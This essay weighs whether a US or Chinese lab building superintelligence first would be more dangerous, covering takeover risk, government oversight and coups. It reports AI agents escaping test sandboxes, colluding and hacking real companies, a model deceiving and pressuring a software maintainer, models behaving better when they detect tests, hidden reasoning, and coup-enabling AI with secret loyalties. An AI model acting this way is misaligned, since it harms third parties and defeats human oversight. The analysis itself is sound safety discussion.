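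Researchers who audited a DeepSeek model found that politically sensitive material often appeared in its written reasoning but was omitted or reworded in its answer. The model withheld information it had, but that is not the same as lying, and it is less worrying than inventing a false history would be. When someone asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen, it may answer that the subject is beyond its scope, much as an American model will decline to explain how to make methamphetamine. If learning to refuse taught models to deceive, American models would have learned to deceive too.

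The test results don't fit well with the second half of the theory, that the habit spreads to other subjects. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come from the same company and fall under the same rules, yet R1 deceived far more often. In a hidden-role game used to measure how well older models deceive, Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver and GPT-4o came second, ahead of every Chinese model. Those models are long out of date, though, and general ability probably explains much of their ranking. A proper experiment would train one of two copies of a model to censor itself, then compare how honest both copies were about something unrelated, such as whether they had finished a piece of code.

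Censorship could also make deception harder to detect. The auditors could tell that DeepSeek was leaving things out of its answers because its reasoning still contained them. If a developer also penalised forbidden content in the reasoning, the model might learn to hide such thoughts there too. People would then lose one of their few ways of catching deception, political or not.

### The 2026 incidents

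The strongest evidence that American developers aren't careful comes from accidents during testing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it later emerged that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

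In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that the models had tried to hide their actions in these cases.

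The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from July. During the institute's testing, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It then replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked no less often, although when researchers asked about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test.

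No similar series of reports has come from China. One possible reason is that American models are better at hacking, since a model that can't break into a company won't do so by accident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. On cyber tasks, it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models and about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Another possible reason is that American developers run more tests, and so have more accidents during them. A company that never tested for dangerous abilities would have no such accidents to report.

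The number of reported incidents depends on how many developers find and disclose, as well as how many occur. If American developers found and disclosed 80% of their incidents and Chinese developers 10%, eight American reports and one Chinese report would each imply ten incidents. Those rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. There has been at least one Chinese case. The Future of Life Institute mentions an Alibaba system that acted without permission, and its reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. So the small number of Chinese reports is very weak evidence that Chinese developers have better control.

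Disclosing mistakes itself lowers risk, because other developers can check whether they have made the same ones. Disclosure in the United States has been mostly voluntary, but that may change. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

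Still, the incidents are evidence against the view that American companies have alignment under control. Several of the companies with the best safety grades failed to keep their agents inside a test environment, and those agents were much weaker than a superintelligence would be. If the best developers make such mistakes under current competition, having a careful developer rather than a careless one build superintelligence may lower p by only a few percentage points.

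### What open weights change

American and Chinese developers differ most clearly in how they release their models. Chinese labs make the best open-weight models, according to Reddy, and developers around the world increasingly use them. American companies also release some, including GPT-OSS and Meta's Llama, but the leading companies keep their strongest models on their own servers.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. That same month Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the model drew praise for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, and also raised questions about security. No government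 could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 in the same way, because people already had copies. They could also train their copies further to remove the safeguards.

Whitehead (2026) reported in December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that an independent tracker of how models behave as agents found large differences between them, with open-weight models doing worst. Since the best open models are mostly Chinese, this result could reflect openness, Chinese training or smaller safety budgets.

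Openness also increases the number of organisations that have to be careful. Suppose each organisation running a very capable model has a 1 percent chance of losing control of it. If 100 organisations run their own copies and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The risk would be lower if organisations learned from each other's failures, or could use their own copies to contain one that escaped.

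ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which Z.ai puts a future model, GLM 6, online for anyone to download, as it did with earlier models. A few days later, security experts discover that GLM 6 can find unknown software flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos can, and rush to warn companies and officials in both countries. By then businesses are already adopting it because it is good and cheap.

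An open release would also take away much of the time the leader could spend on safety. If a Chinese company released a model just short of superintelligence, every well-funded laboratory could use it to speed up its own research, and a developer that had planned to spend six months on safety would find more rivals close behind. But open models also let outsiders look for problems without the developer's permission. Academics with little money can study and alter the weights directly, which some alignment research requires.

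None of this shows that a Chinese developer would publish the weights of a superintelligence. Doing so would give away an enormous advantage, and the government might well forbid it. If the weights stayed private, earlier open-weight models would add to the danger mainly before superintelligence was built, whichever country built it first. If a Chinese developer did publish the weights and people somehow kept control of all the copies, China would not have the monopoly on power that Bessent fears.

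## Which government is more likely to stop a dangerous project?

If careful developers lower the risk by only a few percentage points, a lot may depend on whether a government would step in. Officials would have to learn of the danger while they could still act, decide that stopping the project was worth what they would lose, and be able to make the developer obey. Some people think China's leaders would be more willing than America's to decide to stop.

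### A party that fears rivals

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, described a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who handles both science policy and cybersecurity. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih took this seriously because the Communist Party is afraid that someone abroad or in its own ranks will use AI to usurp its power. He expected the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI to stop the AI if necessary.

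In June 2026 a writer used this interview in an online essay to ask whether people who fear misaligned AI should want China to lead. The writer argued that a regime obsessed with holding on to power would see a superintelligence as something close to an invasion, so people who think worse of the party should trust it more to shut down an AI it doesn't control. American officials, in the writer's view, are reluctant to interfere with private companies and might act only after a public outcry. The writer was firmly against a Chinese win at first but ended up ambivalent.

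Shih's own claims were narrower. When Patel asked what would lead somebody to shut down a model, Shih gave the example of one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could contain it. He was "all but certain" that a person or team at DeepSeek could shut a model down, but he inferred this from the fact that every major Chinese internet company has such a team. Those teams look for forbidden content, and a misaligned model waiting for a chance to act would have no reason to write about Falun Gong.

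The party's fear of betrayal could still help it stop a dangerous project. Officials who can switch off a model for political reasons can also do so for safety, and leaders who fear betrayal may be quick to suspect an AI. But the same fear could make them depend on AI more. Shih said that Xi Jinping has been purging military officers he once promoted. To a leader like that, an AI that censors, informs and polices without joining a faction might look safer than the officials it replaces. If the AI were misaligned, he would have given it much of the power it needed to take over.

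China's leaders also see foreign rivals as a threat to the regime. Shih said Xi wants to win, and a leader who thinks an American superintelligence would end the party's rule has a reason to continue the project even when his own engineers are worried.

### What Beijing's record shows

The essay pointed to several cases in which Beijing had put other goals ahead of faster AI progress. The first was its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had allowed the company to sell to China. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so the refusal slows them down. Beijing's most likely motive is to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which lose sales when Chinese companies buy H200s. Beijing also distrusts American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in an earlier chip, the H20. Neither motive concerns losing control of AI,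 and Shih expected the party to help DeepSeek get chips. The slowdown would also end once Chinese chips were good enough, which might be just when Chinese developers were getting close to superintelligence.

China's government has also publicised rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. In one case, publicised by Beijing's labour authorities in December 2025, a company had dismissed a man who collected map data by hand. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out, and the company argued that AI had caused such a change. The arbitrators disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt AI. Such rulings may reduce what companies will pay for AI, since they can't save as much on wages. But the rulings are meant to protect jobs and prevent unrest, and they don't give officials a reason to halt a training run.

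Rules on AI companions are more relevant, because they deal with harm that a model itself does to people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. It would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide. The draft is evidence that officials will restrict a popular product for safety. But they were trying to prevent emotional dependence, and a model could follow all these rules while pursuing goals of its own.

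The essay's most relevant example is state oversight inside companies. In 2021 state investors took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. But those rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A misaligned model would probably be most dangerous inside the company, where it could help design its successor months before any release.

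80,000 Hours introduced a podcast interview with Sihao Huang, who researches Chinese AI, by asking whether China's regulation reflects "a real commitment to safety or just more information control". Information control, industrial policy and social stability explain more of the regulation in the essay's examples than fear of a runaway AI does.

Chinese officials' statements and writings offer better evidence for such a fear. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That September, China's cybersecurity standards committee made preventing loss of control a principle of its AI safety framework, which is guidance and carries no penalties. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI must be "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human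 control'* (2026).

So some Chinese leaders have at least heard the argument about losing control of AI, and they repeat it in public. It is unclear whether they would give up a lead in AI because of it. No Chinese order to stop an AI project for this reason is publicly known, though the government might well keep such an order secret.

### What each government can do

China's government has the power to stop a dangerous project at a private company. In November 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The following July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York. Both were among the most valuable private companies in the country, and neither fought the decision in court. The government could stop an AI developer such as DeepSeek in the same way, unless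 the developer had already published the model's weights.

The American government has more power than people often assume. The Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June took only days. But a developer ordered to withdraw a product still has the weights. To prevent a takeover, officials might have to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, and the company could ask a court to block them.

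American courts sometimes side with AI companies against the government. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain. The dispute began when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The court protected a developer that wanted more limits on its technology, but a reckless developer could also go to court to delay a shutdown, and even a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal.

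Three proposals in Congress would put the government's power on firmer ground. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in how far they go:

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
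| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about unreleased models. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the emergency power to stop models would apply "when they pose a serious and immediate danger" (press release from her office: *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That threshold works better for a model that is attacking a power grid than for a deceptive one, which would look harmless until it was too late to stop it.

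Timing is a problem too. None of the three was law by 4 December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. On Christiano's estimate, superintelligence could arrive before then.

Congress also has a poor record of passing such bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. One obstacle has been disagreement over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. That objection doesn't apply to the three newer proposals, because none of them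 would override stricter state laws.

### Would Washington use its power?

Trump's statements suggest that the United States government would not stop a dangerous project. On 14 September, he spent the day posting that AI risk was a hoax and asking why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Eight days later, at the United Nations, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and said the Justice Department would watch it closely (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

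Trump's summit with Xi produced a continuing dialogue on AI but no binding agreement, and Trump still meant to leave regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The department mostly pursues people and companies after they have broken the law, which would be too late if an AI had already taken over. It has no team of inspectors to judge whether an unreleased model is safe.

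On 29 September, three days after ruling out brakes, Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Anthropic's Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start. The accord gives no official the power to stop anything, though it mentions possible future laws, and the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

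The administration's conduct has been more cautious than Trump's speeches. Bullock noticed a remarkable shift among its officials after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The suspension of Fable 5 followed in June. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026) reports that by November a federal task force had examined attacks by autonomous AI and possible reporting standards for critical industries. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing.

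Trump calls the danger a hoax, but his government has already pulled a leading model from the market. Officials cited national security, and they may have been thinking of hackers rather than an AI takeover. It would be inconsistent to count the suspension as proof that Washington fears losing control while dismissing China's chip policy because it had another aim. The suspension does show that American officials will sometimes accept a commercial loss, even while Trump insists on staying ahead of China.

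Neither government has shown that it would stop a project it believed was winning the race. Xi's statements on this point are better than Trump's, but he has less to lose by making them because China is behind, and a country that is behind gains from any slowdown both sides observe. American leaders might sound more like Xi if the United States were behind.

### Who would find out in time?

The usual objection to trusting the Chinese government is that its officials hide bad news. Critics tend to cite Chernobyl, where secrecy contributed to the accident as well as delaying the response. In certain conditions, inserting the Soviet reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. Soviet engineers had seen this at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the Chernobyl operators how dangerous it was. In April 1986 they pressed the emergency shutdown button,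 which inserted the rods, and the surge that followed helped to destroy the reactor.

The early spread of COVID-19 is a closer comparison, because China had built a system to prevent that failure. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, the government set up a network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In Wuhan at the end of 2019, local health officials kept early cases out of it. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues. On 14 January 2020, national health officials held a closed teleconference about the threat, but they didn't tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

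The party officials responsible for stopping dangerous projects could fail in the same way. An official stationed at an AI company would have to report problems to superiors who want the company to succeed, and might be punished for a false alarm. An engineer in China who went to a journalist could expect censorship and perhaps prison. Engineers there therefore have to raise concerns with their superiors, which works only if someone higher up wants to hear them.

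News of a dangerous AI project may reach Xi faster than news of the Wuhan outbreak did. Wuhan's first patients were in ordinary hospitals far from him, whereas China has only a few leading AI companies and he has met the head of DeepSeek in person. Shih also thinks Xi is probably better prepared than American leaders, because Chinese experts talk to the top leadership all the time. A famous scientist's warning in Beijing may travel faster than a provincial doctor's. But junior engineers, rather than famous scientists, will probably be the first to notice a model misbehaving.

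Americans have more ways to raise the alarm. Since January 2026, California law has protected employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks and required the companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. Journalists can publish what employees tell them. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on the day of the White House Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

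That report is a credit to the American press, but it came too late to help. Staff warned their managers months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the public learned of the warnings about two months after the attacks. If the agents had been superintelligent, nobody would have had those two months.

Whistleblowing also carries risks in the United States. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was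 his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that most companies have, as its account implies, or punished people for telling an evaluator what it needed to know, as the researchers' account implies. Either way, a colleague considering calling METR now has a reason to hesitate, and the three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company had discouraged open disagreement about safety. But they could write that letter, and people around the world could read about it within days. If a Chinese company had dismissed three researchers in similar circumstances, it might never have made the news.

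The American advantage could shrink as superintelligence gets closer. Many people expect the US government to take over the leading projects before then, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. That project was so secret that Harry Truman wasn't fully briefed on it until almost two weeks after he became president. If the government classified AI research in the same way, an engineer who spoke to a reporter could go to prison in America too. Congress and the courts would still provide some oversight, but much of it would happen in secret.

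### How often would Beijing have to step in?

A somewhat more cautious Chinese government would not be enough to make the case for China building superintelligence first. Suppose that both countries' projects are equally dangerous until a government intervenes, that Washington never does, and that a project Beijing stops can later resume safely. With the earlier values of 1 for the United States and 0.6 for China, if the initial risk is 50 percent, Beijing would have to stop two thirds of the projects that would otherwise kill everyone to offset the difference in value. If the initial risk is 90 percent, it would have to stop only about 7 percent of them.

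Washington might intervene as well, so what counts is the difference between the two. Here is one set of invented figures:

| | Finds out in time | Decides to stop | Can enforce it | Stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| United States | 40% | 25% | 80% | 8% |

China gets the higher figure for enforcement because its government needs no new law to stop a project and faces no independent court. It also gets the higher figure for willingness because its leaders at least say that people could lose control of AI, although the willingness figure is the least certain in the table. The United States does better at finding out about a dangerous project, as long as private companies do the work and their employees can talk about it.

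If the risk starts at 90 percent, these figures reduce it to about 81 percent for China-first and 83 percent for US-first, and that difference is far too small to make up for the gap in value. But if Chinese officials found out in 60 percent of cases instead of 20, they would stop 28.5 percent of dangerous projects and China-first would come out ahead. The result in this example depends on whether anyone would tell the party about a rival AI, whereas people who make the regime-survival argument concentrate on how badly the party would want to stop one.

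Even the figure for willingness is probably too favorable to China-first. A government that turns down foreign chips and slows its companies for the sake of other goals is less likely to build superintelligence first. If China does build it first, the most likely reason is that its leaders abandoned those policies, and they may also have removed the restraints Shih described.

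## If people keep control, how different would the two futures be?

If alignment works and superintelligence does what its owner tells it to, the comparison between the two countries depends only on V, the value of the future if people survive. One participant in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* thinks most people who fear a Chinese win worry that it would lower V rather than that it would make AI takeover more likely.

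The earlier examples gave US-first a V of 1 and China-first a V of 0.6. For the gap to be that large, the winner would need a lot of power over everyone else, and an American winner would have to use it very differently from a Chinese one.

### Would the winner rule the world?

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three things people may fear from a Chinese win. China could overthrow Western governments. It could become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, as many have copied America's. Or it could make its own government impossible to overthrow. Panickssery thinks people usually take warnings about China as warnings of conquest, but does not see China as an aggressive nation and so doubts that conquest is likely.

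China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But a war with a great power would have been ruinous throughout that time, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if it were sure of winning. It also claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force.

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether China would rule the world or only protect its own regime. Suppose life under the Chinese Communist Party is worth 0.5 and life elsewhere is worth 1. If China ruled the world, V would be 0.5. If it only protected its regime, about 17 percent of the world's people would live under the party, and V would be about 0.92. But US-first would also be worth about 0.92 if Washington left the Chinese government alone, because the same people would still live under the party. So if China would only protect its regime, there is a gap only if an American superintelligence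 would bring the party down, and trying to do that could start a nuclear war.

Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, doesn't describe conquest either. In the bad scenario of Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster, sells cheap data centres to poorer countries and gets its hackers into more of the world's infrastructure. In the good scenario, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. The company writes that calling the competition a race falsely implies a finish line.

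Anthropic's case for an American lead mostly compares two futures in which the countries remain rivals and neither rules the other. Even in its bad scenario, China doesn't build superintelligence first. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the export controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Lasting dominance probably requires the fast takeoff that Alexander described, and perhaps also a way to disarm a nuclear power. A reader of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* pointed out that the losing side could retaliate with nuclear weapons if it weren't disarmed. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could find every missile submarine.

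### Who would give the orders?

Even a country that dominated the world would not be a single decision-maker. In an online essay, a US investor considers eight ways power might be distributed after superintelligence, aiming to make people who worry about authoritarianism less concerned about which country is first. The investor sets extinction aside and assumes that AI obeys at least one person.

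| Who holds power | What happens | The investor's preference |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | Whoever controls the only superintelligence takes over the world | None, because the ruler's character matters more |
| A benevolent AI | An AI rules for the good of a nation, humanity or all sentient beings | None that is clear |
| Several equal AIs | Rival projects end up about level | None, because being first brings no lasting advantage |
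| Shareholders | An AI company becomes something like a world government | US, mildly |
| Manipulated democracy | Advertising money and foreign propaganda decide elections | China, weakly |
| Democracy abandoned | Elites no longer need ordinary people's consent | US, very slightly, for its culture |
| Improved government | AI gives voters or party members excellent advice | Little or none |
| Governments little changed | AI stays out of politics and people keep the systems they have | US, clearly |

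In the first scenario a single person controls everything, whether Xi, Trump or the head of an AI company. The investor thinks few such people would submit to voters, but most would still treat people well. A ruler who can't lose power gains little by hurting anyone, and with superhuman advice even slight altruism would do a lot of good. The danger is that the ruler could be a psychopath. The investor thinks leaders differ far more within each country than between the two, and cites Ronald Reagan and Deng Xiaoping as fairly non-psychopathic leaders.

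A reader objected that Deng approved the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters. The investor knew this, and replied that so many politicians want to keep their party in power that it isn't much evidence of psychopathy. That may be true, but it makes the test very easy to pass. The leaders who ordered the crackdown may all have been psychologically normal, yet troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, in Beijing that June.

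A benevolent AI would rule for the benefit of whichever group its designers cared about. The investor thinks Americans have a better record of helping distant strangers, but only a minority of American leaders share that altruism. Individualism might also make an American project less willing to compromise with outsiders.

The shareholder scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has proposed that investors around the world own the company that builds advanced AI. The investor says that Hong Kong's rules for listed companies are better than America's, but that Chinese courts often decide disputes by personal connections and Chinese rules keep most foreigners from getting votes in a company. The investor would rather see US shareholders in control, partly because the investor is one, but finds rich Chinese shareholders much less frightening than the Communist Party.

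China does better only on manipulated democracy. A professional elite runs its government, so attack ads and foreign posts on social media have less effect on policy. But a manipulator would have to sway millions of voters to change American policy this way, and might need to sway only a few dozen officials in Beijing. The party's worst disaster, the famine of the Great Leap Forward, happened partly because officials exaggerated harvests to please Mao. The investor expects that a superintelligence would have less need to lie to leaders, but an obedient one might still flatter a leader who enjoyed it.

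In the sixth scenario, both countries end up about equally authoritarian. According to one theory, Western elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes and revolution. AI workers are unlikely to strike and military drones are unlikely to join a rebellion, so elites might decide they no longer need elections.

The investor clearly prefers the United States only if governments hardly change, which the investor considers the least likely scenario. If that scenario has a 10 percent chance and a value gap of 0.6, it adds only 0.06 to the average gap. Overall, the investor slightly prefers a US developer.

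This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the builder's nationality affects which scenario comes about. Suppose that rule by one person or a small group is worth 0.4 and a future with widely shared power is worth 1, whichever country is first. Within each scenario there is no gap at all. But if US-first leads to concentrated power 40 percent of the time and China-first does so 80 percent of the time, then

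V_US = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.76

V_China = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

and the gap is 0.24. The investor does say that influencing which scenario we end up in is much more important than who is first. If nationality is one of the influences, though, that is a reason to care about it.

### The case for a large gap

Power in China is already concentrated. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on liberal democracy, which includes free elections, civil liberties, and limits on the executive from courts and legislatures. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for 2025. The American nonprofit Freedom House publishes its own rating of political rights and civil liberties, most recently in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

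| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.57, 51st of 179 | 0.04, 171st of 179 |
| Freedom House (out of 100) | 81, Free | 9, Not Free |

Freedom House gives China minus 2 out of 40 for political rights. The score can be negative because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes a territory's ethnic composition to destroy a culture or tip the political balance. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026), Beijing is forcibly assimilating Tibetans and Uyghurs, and several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned in Xinjiang.

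Such a government still depends on people to carry out its orders, and people sometimes refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison and other officers obeyed. In East Germany that autumn, the security forces held back from the crowds in Leipzig, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

Anthropic worries that AI would free authoritarian rulers from needing people to watch the population and enforce their orders, because machines could do both. In Xinjiang, facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications already let the security agencies control more people than human officers could alone. More capable AI would make such a system cheaper and harder to escape.

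AI could also make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, subordinates betray him, later leaders want something different or a foreign power intervenes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could deal with nearly all of these threats. A ruler could store his aims in a digital mind that never ages. Many copies in different places could check one another for errors, and the regime could consult the original mind about what it would have wanted in a new situation. If the regime could also defend itself against any outsider, they think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

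The lock-in argument applies to any set of values, including those of an American president or company. Lock-in makes the differences between the two countries' futures last longer, but it doesn't determine which future is better.

Alexander doubts that the cruelty would continue after a singularity. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that Xi put the Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that after a singularity he would be too powerful for anyone to revolt against. An Australian writer who would prefer the US to build superintelligence first partly agrees, arguing that tiny drones could stop an armed rebel at the last moment, so the party would have less reason to police what people say. The writer tentatively expects that people in such a future would be fairly well off on average.

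Superintelligence would remove fear as a motive for repression, but it would also remove most of the effort. Today a regime has to decide whether silencing a harmless critic is worth an officer's time. If it took no officer's time, mild dislike would be reason enough. Regimes also have motives other than fear. A party that wants people to be loyal, or wants Tibetans to become more like Han Chinese, may go on wanting this when they pose no threat. The Australian writer concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure.

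A comfortable future could still fall far short of the best possible one. Over the past few centuries, many people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. The best future may depend on moral ideas as strange to us as animal welfare would have been to a medieval lord. The writer thinks that most past ideas of this kind came from the West, and that a society where people can argue freely is more likely to find new ones and act on them.

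Suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and a comfortable future that never improves morally is worth 0.1. If a free society finds the best future one time in three and otherwise ends up with the comfortable one, its V is about 0.4, four times the value of the comfortable future. This is probably the strongest argument for a large gap, because it holds even if the party treats everyone kindly. But it depends on guesses about how much better the best future is and how often a free society would find it, and nobody knows how to check either guess.

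The historical part of the argument is weaker. Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone more than two thousand years before the British utilitarians. The West has spread the idea of animal rights, but also the belief that some people deserve to suffer forever, and the United States has vast factory farms of its own. Taiwan scores 0.70 on V-Dem's index, well above the United States, so the obstacle on the mainland is the party rather than Chinese culture. The party's outlook has changed several times in a century and might change again unless someone makes it permanent first.

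### Could someone seize power in America?

The case that the two futures would differ little is mostly about how badly things could go if the United States builds superintelligence first. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI.

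*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants. AI that surpasses top experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace many of them. A president might order an automated army to obey him personally, and no general could refuse. An AI company might instead supply the army with systems that pass every test but secretly take orders from the company's chief executive. Or a few people might keep the most capable model for themselves and use it to plan a takeover that nobody else could foresee.

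All three methods would also work in China, but they would mostly replace one small group with another there, while in the United States they would end a democracy. If the possibility of a coup raises the chance of concentrated power after a US win from 40 to 60 percent, and the chance after a Chinese win stays at 80 percent, the gap in the earlier example falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

American institutions have also become weaker at preventing this. V-Dem's score for the United States fell by 0.18 in a single year, the largest fall of any country. Nord and colleagues report that, for the first time in over 50 years, the United States does not meet their definition of a liberal democracy. Elections remain stable "for now", but the score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Congress is one of the bodies that would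 have to stop a president from building an army loyal only to him.

Freedom House reports a smaller decline. It lowered its US score from 84 to 81, which it says tied with one other country for the sharpest drop among the 88 countries it rates Free. Pew Research Center compared three outside ratings and found that all of them show American democracy weakening over the past decade. The United States is still far more democratic than China on all of these measures.

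It is hard to know how well the scores apply to a world with superintelligence. They measure how governments behave while those governments still need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Few people before the industrial revolution could have predicted mass democracy, nationalism or the welfare state, and superintelligence may bring surprises just as large. The scores also can't be used to predict which people will have access to a superintelligence when somebody first gains control of it.

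But that person will have to overcome whatever institutions exist at the time. An American president would face judges, state governments, journalists and an opposition party, any of which might raise the alarm. Xi would face far fewer obstacles. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, as Christiano thinks is possible, those institutions will be much the same as they are now and Trump will still be president. The common reply that a later administration could be trusted applies only if superintelligence arrives after January 2029.

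Some people expect ordinary American politics to produce a bad result even without a coup. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that how a country shares wealth now suggests how it would share abundance, and that American-built AI would probably help lock in an oligarchy. It calls that outcome "still hell", even though it might be preferable to a Chinese oligarchy.

Readers disagreed about how different the two futures would be in the replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a question from someone who is a citizen of neither country. One thought the Chinese Communist Party was more likely to share the wealth from AI, because China has its capitalists under control. Another answered that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters would get a few chances to change course before anything became permanent.

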